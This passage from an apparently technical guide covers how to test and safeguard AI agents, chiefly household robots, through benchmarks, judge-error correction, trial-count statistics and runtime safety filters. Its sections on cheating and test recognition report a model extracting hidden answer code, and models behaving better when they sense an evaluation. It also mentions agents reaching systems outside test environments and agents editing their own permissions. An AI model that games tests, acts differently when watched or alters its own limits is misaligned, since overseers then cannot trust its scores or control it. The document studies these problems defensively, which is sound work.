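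Some pairs of runs should differ in only one respect. If the tester swaps the pill box for a tin of mints of the same size and the robot leaves each one on the table, it may just be avoiding small boxes. Another pair should keep the scene the same and change only the request, for example to "clear only the glasses", to check that the robot is using the words.

Testers can run these scenarios first in simulation, where a dropped knife can't hurt anyone, then on a real robot with harmless stand-ins, and finally in homes with a supervisor present. At each stage they should test whole tasks as well as single movements, because errors compound over many steps, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

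### Whether the simulator predicts reality

To check a simulator, engineers run the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on real robots, then compare the scores. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated copies of real scenes, which its software builds from a few minutes of video. Across six scenes, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, and the lowest was 0.81. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on real robots ranged from good to poor.

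A simulator should also reveal the weaknesses that the agent would show in the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm on nine tabletop tasks, using five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most, followed by changed layouts.

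| Simulator | Average correlation with real success | Most damaging change in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.79 | Unfamiliar objects |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | Changed layout |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | Changed layout (no test of unfamiliar objects) |

The first two averages look fairly high, but they are based on only five policies. REALM's correlation for changed layouts was 0.87, and with five points the standard 95% interval around that figure is about −0.1 to 0.99. The results also varied with the type of change. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the right order when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the lighting and image quality changed.

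Fine-tuning the policies on a little simulator data raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. With 20 demonstrations per task, however, REALM was worse at showing which changes do damage than it was without fine-tuning. The maker also has to show that results from the fine-tuned policy apply to the one it will release.

Even a perfect correlation would not show how often the robot fails. If three versions of the table robot succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in real kitchens and 90%, 93% and 96% of the time in simulation, the correlation is 1. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, but its failure rate for the worst version is 10%, when the real rate is 40%. A maker can use such a simulator to choose between versions, but not to claim that one is safe enough.

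In driving, an easier alternative to simulation is to measure how far a policy's predicted path lies from a recorded one. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that such scores correlate with driving performance in a simulator even more poorly than earlier work had suggested. Simulation can match real driving much more closely. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with simulated versions of the same scenes under the same policy, and found correlations above 0.9 for distance to the nearest vehicle and distance from the lane's centre. At intersections, combining 138 real scenes with 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle as 807 real scenes would have.

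The same kind of comparison gave a correlation of only 0.07 for a four-legged robot's error in following speed commands, so engineers have to check a simulator separately for each robot and each measurement. *Sim2Val* presents a method for estimating averages and says that rare, severe failures need separate tests.

Some newer simulators replace the physics program with a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would see. Jain and colleagues found that one such network generated false events when the robot touched objects, and so ranked policies wrongly. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard across eight policies, which suggests rapid progress. But GPT-4o scored the simulated runs, so the figure depends on its scoring as well as on the simulator.

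### Paired safe and dangerous scenes

A robot that fails to carry out a dangerous instruction may have declined it or just dropped the object. To distinguish these cases, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each dangerous scene with safe ones that need the same type of movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a hob. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The room and starting conditions also stay the same. Only the object or its destination changes, along with the matching words in the instruction.

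The benchmark has 51 dangerous scenarios, covering food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and injury to people. For the main experiment, the researchers trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and then tested them on ten pairs. They recorded how often each model completed the task, and how often it reached the point where completion was imminent, such as bringing a fork to a socket. Averaged over the ten pairs, the results were:

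| Model | Completed the safe task | Completed the dangerous task | Came to the brink of the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

All four models completed the dangerous version of a task nearly as often as the safe one, and both rates rose as training went on. OpenVLA-OFT completed dangerous tasks least often, but it could hardly do the safe ones either. The researchers then tested π0 on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

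The most effective remedy was to add to the training data an equal number of automatically generated demonstrations in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, approached the objects and then returned to its resting position. In simulation, π0's rate of dangerous completions fell from 33% to 4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss on the safe tasks.

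That is a large effect for an easy change, but the refusal demonstrations came from the same scenario templates as the tests, so the result doesn't show that the robot would refuse a request involving a danger that was missing from its training. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly on pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked most alike, such as handing an object to a baby.

HazardArena also includes requests that are themselves dangerous, such as telling the robot to put a fork in a socket. A householder is more likely to say "clear the table" without thinking of the pill box. The makers of the table robot would need additional pairs with the same wording but different scenes.

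### Making the test itself safe

In the physical trials, Chen and colleagues disconnected the power strip from the mains, used a soft mannequin as the baby and left the cigarette unlit. A supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach. These stand-ins look like the real hazards, but a mannequin doesn't crawl towards the robot or grab its arm. Testers therefore still need to run supervised trials in real homes, starting with tasks that the robot has handled well with stand-ins. If the supervisor steps in, the testers should count the run as a failure unless they can show that the robot would have recovered.

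Software tests can do harm too. In 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems outside their test environments. A test environment therefore needs its own hazard analysis before the first run. For a coding agent, this means listing every network, account and password the agent could reach, and working out what damage the agent could do if the isolation failed.

### Errors in judging the results

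For each run, someone has to decide whether the robot completed the task, whether it broke a safety requirement, and what else it changed in the room. People make mistakes when the camera hides something, as with the gripper that only seemed to hold an object, and their standards drift over time. Chen and colleagues scored their physical trials from synchronised videos taken at the robot's wrist and from across the room, using separate labels for completing the dangerous act, starting it, doing part of it and not engaging. A second scorer who doesn't know which version of the robot is in the video can show how often the first is mistaken or biased.

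Model judges are cheaper, but they also miss some kinds of danger. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, an image and an instruction and asked whether the robot's next step could cause harm. Averaged over seven categories of danger, the model caught 77% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy danger but no danger to property. For example, it allowed the robot to throw valuables in the bin. The researchers intended the judge to block dangerous actions, but the same errors would distort a test score.

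Suppose the table robot does something dangerous in 2% of runs and a judge with those average error rates scores them. The judge flags 0.02 × 0.77 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.3% of runs, and only about one flag in seven is correct. If the testers know both error rates, they can recover the true figure:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.113 − 0.10) / (0.77 − 0.10), or 2%. But if they believe the false-alarm rate is 11% rather than 10%, the same formula gives about 0.5%. When dangerous behaviour is rare, a small error in the judge's estimated error rates can affect the result more than the robot's own behaviour does. The formula fails for the property category, because the judge flagged nothing there, safe or dangerous.

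Testers should measure a model judge's accuracy on runs that people have already scored, including staged failures of every kind on the hazard list. During the real tests, people should check all the runs the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Where a sensor can settle a question, as with the tilt of a mug, neither a model nor a person needs to judge it.

### When the agent cheats

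An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the test. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

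| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

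For a release decision, it makes sense to score cheating as failure, because the user wanted the task done within the rules. But this can understate the model's capabilities, which matter when estimating how much damage it could do. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

A tester should therefore choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, publish the outcome under each alternative rule, and report the cheating separately as a finding. The same applies to robots. If the table robot learns to pull a cloth over the dirty plates and the test only checks a camera image for visible dishes, every such run will count as a success.

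### When the agent recognises a test

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the test underestimates how often it will misbehave in use. For example, an agent might break a rule in 0.1% of tasks when it thinks it is being tested and in 5% when it does not. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 0.6%. If it almost never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will break the rule in about 5% of tasks there, roughly eight times the measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 0.6% estimate without correcting it.

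*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks rules. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models took such actions. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. The effect evidently depends on the model, so a developer can't rely on another model's result.

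If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary conversation using each model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the classifier's results barely agreed with the signs in the answers on individual prompts. The classifier may partly have detected differences in style, because the test prompts and the conversations came from different collections.

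This limits a common check, in which developers compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates in both settings, except in tests where someone tries to talk the model out of its rules. Similar rates cannot show that the model took the tests for real use, although a large difference would show that a test is too artificial. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because it mentioned being tested so often.

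A better approach is to make tests resemble ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use, but stayed within 2.6 times the real rate in tests that simulated real use. Making tests realistic is harder for dangerous tasks that nobody yet gives to AI systems, because the task itself can make a model suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that such a test can still be fair if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

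A similar problem can arise even if a robot doesn't reason about tests. If people corrected it only in a laboratory with a supervisor beside the table, it may have learned to move carefully only in those surroundings. Testers can check for this by repeating the task in an ordinary kitchen, with the supervisor watching by video from the next room.

### Investigating failures and retesting

When the robot fails, the testers replay the recordings and then repeat the scene with one thing changed. They run each version several times because the policy's choices are partly random. For example, if the robot carries away a pill box that was under a napkin, they remove the napkin. If the robot now leaves the box alone, it probably failed to see the box before. If it still takes the box, the error is more likely in its judgement about medicine, which a better camera won't fix.

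After a repair, the testers rerun the old scenarios, since new training can damage skills that worked before. They also need scenarios the developers have not seen. If the robot passes the original test after training on 200 pill boxes under napkins, this shows only that it has learned to handle that situation. Testing it with a hearing aid under a newspaper or an inhaler in a fruit bowl would show whether the repair extends to other people's medical things.

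Each scenario can serve as an unseen test only once, because developers will study any scenario the agent fails and may train the agent on it. A team that expects five rounds of repair should therefore set aside at least five batches of scenarios before testing begins.

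## Calculating how much evidence is enough

Suppose the table robot has cleared 500 tables in testing without hurting anyone. Its makers want to use that record to put an upper bound on how often the robot will do harm in use. The calculation is short, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in tests of learned agents. Goodloe points out that examples held back from training support at best a statistical argument about inputs a learned system has not seen.

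### When nothing goes wrong

Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in one task. If p is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all go cleanly is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that p is below some limit, the tester picks n so that a robot exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 trials after rounding up. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so the 500 clean tables support a limit of only about 6 in 1,000. If each trial takes ten minutes, including resetting the table, 2,995 trials take one robot about 500 hours.

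The 95% confidence describes the test, which wrongly passes a robot at or above the limit at most 5% of the time. It does not mean this robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

A single failure makes the test much longer. The tester now has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 4,742 with one failure and 6,294 with two. If the testers stop at 2,995 trials with one failure, they can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000.

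Robots that meet the limit often fail this test too. A robot with half the permitted failure rate has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. The makers therefore need either a robot with a failure rate far below the limit or a test plan that allows for some failures from the start.

### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 and n, the number of miles the cars must drive without a death, is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered roughly 1.3 million miles in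 six years.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, they would need more than 11 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula. It should matter little for the two larger figures, because nearly 100 deaths would be expected over each distance.

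Testing the rate of more common events takes far less driving. A fleet needs 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving for the hundred cars, to show that its injury rate is no higher than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. The human benchmark is uncertain because people underreport injuries, and it also changes over time. The death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. A lower confidence level also greatly reduces the evidence needed. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would cut the table robot's 2,995 trials to 693.

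In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND conclusion but says its main condition is that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. No developer would freeze its software for 12.5 years. Robotaxi fleets can drive many miles in service, but passengers are already taking the risk during those miles.

### Succeeding every time

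A household that asks a robot to clear the table every evening needs to know how reliably it succeeds on repeated attempts, as well as its average success rate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit a robot carrying hot tea, because a later success doesn't undo a spill.

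If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. It rises to 100% with 10 successes and falls to about 2% with 8. The estimate is right on average but varies widely for a single task, so a tester needs many tasks or many runs of each.

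Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another robot always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 58%. The second robot is easier to manage because its failures are confined to certain tasks, which the makers can exclude or give to a person. But a household that requests one of the harder tasks every night has only a 17% chance of eight successes in a row.

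#### τ-bench then and now

τ-bench measures how well software agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database while following a written policy. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent has given the customer the required information.

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If every shop task had been equally hard, a success rate of 61.2% would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Yao and colleagues also warn that a successful run can still break the policy, for example when the agent issues a return without the customer's confirmation. The benchmark's success rate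 can therefore be higher than the safe success rate, which counts only tasks that the agent completed correctly without breaking a safety requirement.

These scores are now out of date, and researchers later found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used only the other 26, along with 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran each task five times.

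Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over the two years. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs, even when the researchers removed deliberate randomness from the models that allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

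The consistency score in this study is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Five runs are also too few to estimate pass^8 directly. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses another measure, pass^k divided by the average success rate. In the example with 90% success, that ratio is 0.48 for the evenly reliable robot and 0.65 for the other.

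The safety results were better. The latest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than earlier ones, although a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% can still have a good average.

### What breaks the calculation

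**Correlated trials.** Suppose the 3,000 trials take place in 30 kitchens, with 100 in each. If the robot's failures depend mostly on the kitchen, perhaps because its camera can't see glass tables, later trials in the same kitchen add little information. If the kitchen completely determines the outcome, the testers effectively have 30 observations, and a record with no failures lets them conclude only that fewer than about 1 kitchen in 10 causes the failure. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per kitchen, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same kitchen. Even with ρ at 0.05, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 500 independent ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot handling, applies this reasoning to objects. The evidence for a claim about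 unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the testers tried, not how many times the robot picked them up.

Testers set up scenes with pill boxes and knives, so the failure rate in the tests isn't the rate in ordinary use. But testing a random sample of tables is inefficient. If 1 table in 50 has a pill box, 2,995 random tables include about 60 with one, and zero failures on those 60 still leave an upper limit of nearly 5% on the failure rate when a pill box is present. A thousand staged trials with pill boxes and no failures lower that limit to 0.3%. Since only 1 table in 50 has a pill box, these tables add just 0.3% × 1/50, or 0.006 percentage points, to the limit for all tables. This calculation is valid only if the 1 in 50 figure is correct and the staged scenes resemble real ones.

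Retraining an agent resets the count of clean trials to zero unless its makers can justify carrying some evidence over. They also can't fix the cause of a failure, delete that failure from the record and keep the 2,000 clean trials before it, because those trials tested the version that failed.

The robot can meet its failure limit in testing but exceed it in use if the mix of users changes. Suppose it fails in 0.05% of tasks for residents and 1% for visitors, whose requests are vaguer. If visitors give 2% of the test requests, the overall failure rate is 0.07%, which is within the limit of 0.1%. In homes where visitors give 30% of the requests, the rate is 0.34%.

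**Repeated peeking.** Suppose a team sees one failure in 2,995 trials, then continues to 4,742 and passes the robot if there are no more failures. Each trial count is correct for a test planned at that length, but the robot now has two chances to pass. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%. If the team also allows two failures in 6,294 trials, the figure is 9.4%, and it keeps rising with every further extension.

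### Tests that allow early stopping

A sequential test lets the team look at the results after every trial without raising the error rate. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the robot is unsafe. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each trial by

(chance of this result if p = 1 in 10,000) / (chance of this result if p = 1 in 1,000)

A clean trial multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the score isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and pass the robot as soon as the score reaches 20. That takes 3,327 clean trials, and each failure adds about 2,557 more. Being able to check the score at any time adds 332 trials when there are no failures. The error guarantee holds even if the guess of 1 in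 10,000 is wrong, but a bad guess makes the test slower.

The savings are larger when engineers compare two policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method that multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials, where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The method sets the stake ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before it receives each pair's results. If ξ stays at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and eight such pairs in a row raise it above 20.

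Results can include partial credit, so a robot that clears nine plates out of ten scores higher than one that never moves. On existing data from over 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods that fix the number in advance. The method allows evaluators to check results before testing ends, but it assumes that trials are independent, so it doesn't account for similarities between trials run in the same 30 kitchens. It also compares average performance, so a new policy can come out ahead even if it scalds people more often.

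### Making rare events common in simulation

Suppose a mug slips in 1 of every 10,000 carries, and a few of those slips scald someone. Engineers could simulate millions of ordinary carries and wait. With importance sampling, they instead make the mug slip in 1 simulated carry out of 10 and count each resulting scald as only a thousandth of a scald. If 10,000 such runs produce 50 scalds, the estimated rate is

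(50 / 10,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 5 in a million

Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce as many. But the estimate depends on the assumed slip rate, and if real mugs slip once in 1,000 carries, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The estimate is also of little use for judging scalds that start some other way, such as a child knocking the arm. More runs reduce the random error but don't correct either mistake.

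Real trials can correct for some of a simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for average real performance. In such methods, engineers run some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot, measure the average difference, and use it to adjust the average from the larger set of simulated trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one method that pairs trials reduces the number of physical trials needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are unrelated.

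That saving is modest and doesn't extend to rare failures. If 100 paired scenes contain no scalds in either version, the real scald rate could still be almost 3%, so the pairs can't confirm a simulated rate of 5 in a million.

### Using what engineers already know

Aircraft makers claim failure rates too low to confirm by testing. A critical system is allowed to fail about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. With no other information, n hours without failure give only about a 50–50 chance of another n hours without failure. The makers' confidence comes mostly from knowing how the system works.

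Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with testing. Suppose the design evidence makes engineers 95% sure that a system has no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that after n hours without a failure, the engineers can expect another 10n failure-free hours. They add that a new product doesn't need evidence for its whole service life before release. If the few units sold in the first year will run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough, and the first year's operation then provides evidence for the next year's larger fleet.

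Most of the confidence comes from the 95% prior belief. The chance of another 10n clean hours is at least 95% before the test and about 96% after it, under the least favourable assumption about the remaining 5%. If the prior belief is wrong, the tenfold gain disappears. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems with learned parts qualify, because nobody understands those parts well enough to justify such a belief. The argument could still work for the short monitor program that limits the robot's arm speed.

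### A robot evaluation with proper intervals

According to Snyder and colleagues, robot researchers usually run only 10 to 60 trials and often don't check whether the differences they find could be due to chance. At 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and 60 with a rate of almost 5%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that even RoboArena, a comparison across seven institutions with thousands of trials, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

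The TRI LBM Team (2025) did much better in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, tested whether training a robot on hundreds of tasks helps it with a particular one. They compared policies trained on a single task, on many tasks, and on many tasks with further refinement on one. They ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. In simulation, they ran 200 for each combination. They ran the physical trials blind and in random order so that the operators' expectations could not favour one policy.

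The researchers calculated a range of plausible true values for each success rate, assuming beforehand that every rate was equally likely. With 25 successes in 50 trials, the 95% range is about 37% to 63%. Two policies with success rates near 50% therefore have to differ by about 20 percentage points to tell them apart with 50 trials each, and by about 10 points with 200 each.

Across all the tasks included in the broad training, the refined policies clearly beat the single-task ones, but results on individual tasks were often inconclusive. In simulation, the refined policy was detectably better on only 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, but on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. Without refinement, the broadly trained policy was indistinguishable from the single-task policy in 5 of 8 physical comparisons and worse in the other 3. The policies in those 5 comparisons may still differ, since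 a gap of 10 points could easily go undetected.

The intervals also apply only to the networks tested. Training the same design again could produce a better or worse policy, and the intervals don't include that variation. After the trials, the team found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have made the unrefined policy perform worse. The team had also deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easier to see. The absolute rates therefore don't show how reliable a policy would be in a home.

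### What each claim needs

The table shows these calculations for claims that the makers of the table robot or a driverless car might want to make. The trial counts assume independent trials of unchanged software under conditions that match real use.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Feasible before release? |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate is known to within 10 percentage points | About 100 trials | Yes, in a few days |
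| The new version succeeds 20 points more often than the old one | About 100 blind, randomised trials of each, or a sequential test | Yes |
| The agent succeeds eight times running on the same task | At least eight runs, and preferably more, of each of many tasks | Yes for software; slow for robots |
| The robot mishandles fewer than 5% of unfamiliar objects | 59 different new objects with no failure | Yes |
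| Dangerous failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 clean trials, or 4,742 with one failure | Yes, with about 500 to 800 robot-hours |
| Dangerous failures occur in fewer than 1 in a million tasks | About 3 million clean trials | Not by testing alone; the makers need enforced limits, or simulation with well-supported event rates |
| A driverless car's death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate | 275 million miles without a death | Not by test driving alone |

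## Limiting and monitoring the agent as it acts

Testing alone can't show that the table robot scalds someone in fewer than one in a million tasks. For harms that rare, its makers have to restrict what the policy can do and add separate components that step in when it goes wrong. The four main mechanisms for doing this need different information and have different amounts of time to act.

| Mechanism | What it must observe | How fast it must act | What it misses |
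|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Who is making a request, and for what | When the request arrives; a short delay does no harm | Harmful use of a permitted ability |
| Rule check | The proposed action and every fact the rule mentions | Before the action starts; milliseconds for a coded rule, often seconds for a model | Dangers that no rule covers |
| Safety filter with a fallback controller | Positions, speeds, the load and the distance to people | In every control cycle, usually within hundredths of a second | Dangers that its sensors can't measure |
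| Failure detector | Recent history, such as progress, forces and unfamiliar images | Early enough for the fallback to work | Sudden failures |

### Permission limits

A permission limit removes an ability, so nobody has to judge each use of it. The developer lists what the task requires and gives the agent an account or tool that can do only that. The system that controls the resource then rejects every other request. A read-only database connection works this way and would have stopped the Replit deletion. In the table robot, the motor controllers can cap the gripping force regardless of the policy's output.

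The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Tsai and colleagues explicitly assume that parts of a robot may fail but cannot bypass the safety mechanism. A coding agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions violates that assumption.

Permission limits need little information and no fast reactions, so they are a sensible place to start. But an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong file, and a robot with permission to lift plates can drop one on a child.

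### Rule checks on proposed actions

In a rule check, a separate program compares each action the agent proposes with a list of rules before the action takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is pouring, the condition is that the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, and the response is to stop. This lets the agent pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. Other responses are to ask the user, carry out a preset action, or return the problem to the model for another attempt.

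AgentSpec was tested on a household agent given ten categories of dangerous instruction, such as those that could cause fires or electric shocks. Without AgentSpec's rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any category, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

That is a small drawback, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the zeros show that rules can stop hazards somebody has listed. A harder test had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules from a few examples, then applied them to new cases. For the household agent, those rules caught 71% of the dangerous cases, and about 96% of their interventions were justified. In driving, where the model received no example scenarios, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, compared with all eight for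 the handwritten rules.

A rule also depends on other sources for its facts. If the robot's vision system labels the laptop a tray, the rule about pouring won't help. Some facts concern the past, such as whether the robot has washed a knife since it cut raw chicken. Tsai and colleagues point out that completing the washing step in the plan does not prove that the washing worked. They would keep the restriction until a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model justifies lifting it.

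### Safety filters and fallback controllers

A safety filter checks the policy's motor commands many times a second. For each command, it calculates where the arm would be afterwards and whether a fallback controller could still bring the arm to a safe state from there. If so, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes the nearest command that meets the condition, or the fallback takes over. The fallback is simple enough for engineers to analyse, and might only brake the arm along its current path.

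Suppose the robot's hand moves at speed v towards a person d metres away, who may approach at speed u. The filter needs τ seconds to react, and the arm can brake at a metres per second squared. The hand stops before they meet if

d > vτ + v²/(2a) + u(τ + v/a)

The first two terms are the distance the hand covers while reacting and braking. The last is the distance the person covers in that time. With v = 0.4 m/s, τ = 0.05 s, a = 4 m/s² and u = 1.5 m/s, the hand needs to be 0.27 m from the person. If the person is only 0.2 m away, the filter has to cut the hand's speed to about 0.27 m/s.

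When the gripper holds a full mug of tea, braking at 4 m/s² tilts the surface of the tea by about 22°, although the makers' draft requirement keeps the mug within 10° of upright. To keep the surface within the same 10°, the arm can brake at only about 1.7 m/s², and the distance it needs rises to 0.50 m. A filter that assumes an empty gripper would let the arm come too close to the person and then either hit them or spill tea on them. The makers therefore have to test the fallback with full mugs, the heaviest permitted load and the arm at full reach, and the filter must take into account which case applies.

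Braking may not be enough for a robot holding a hot pan, because there may be no clear surface within reach to set it on by the time a detector detects a problem. Tsai and colleagues call this losing protection viability, meaning the robot has no justified way left to satisfy the requirement. To avoid this, the robot should check before lifting the pan that it will have somewhere to put it down.

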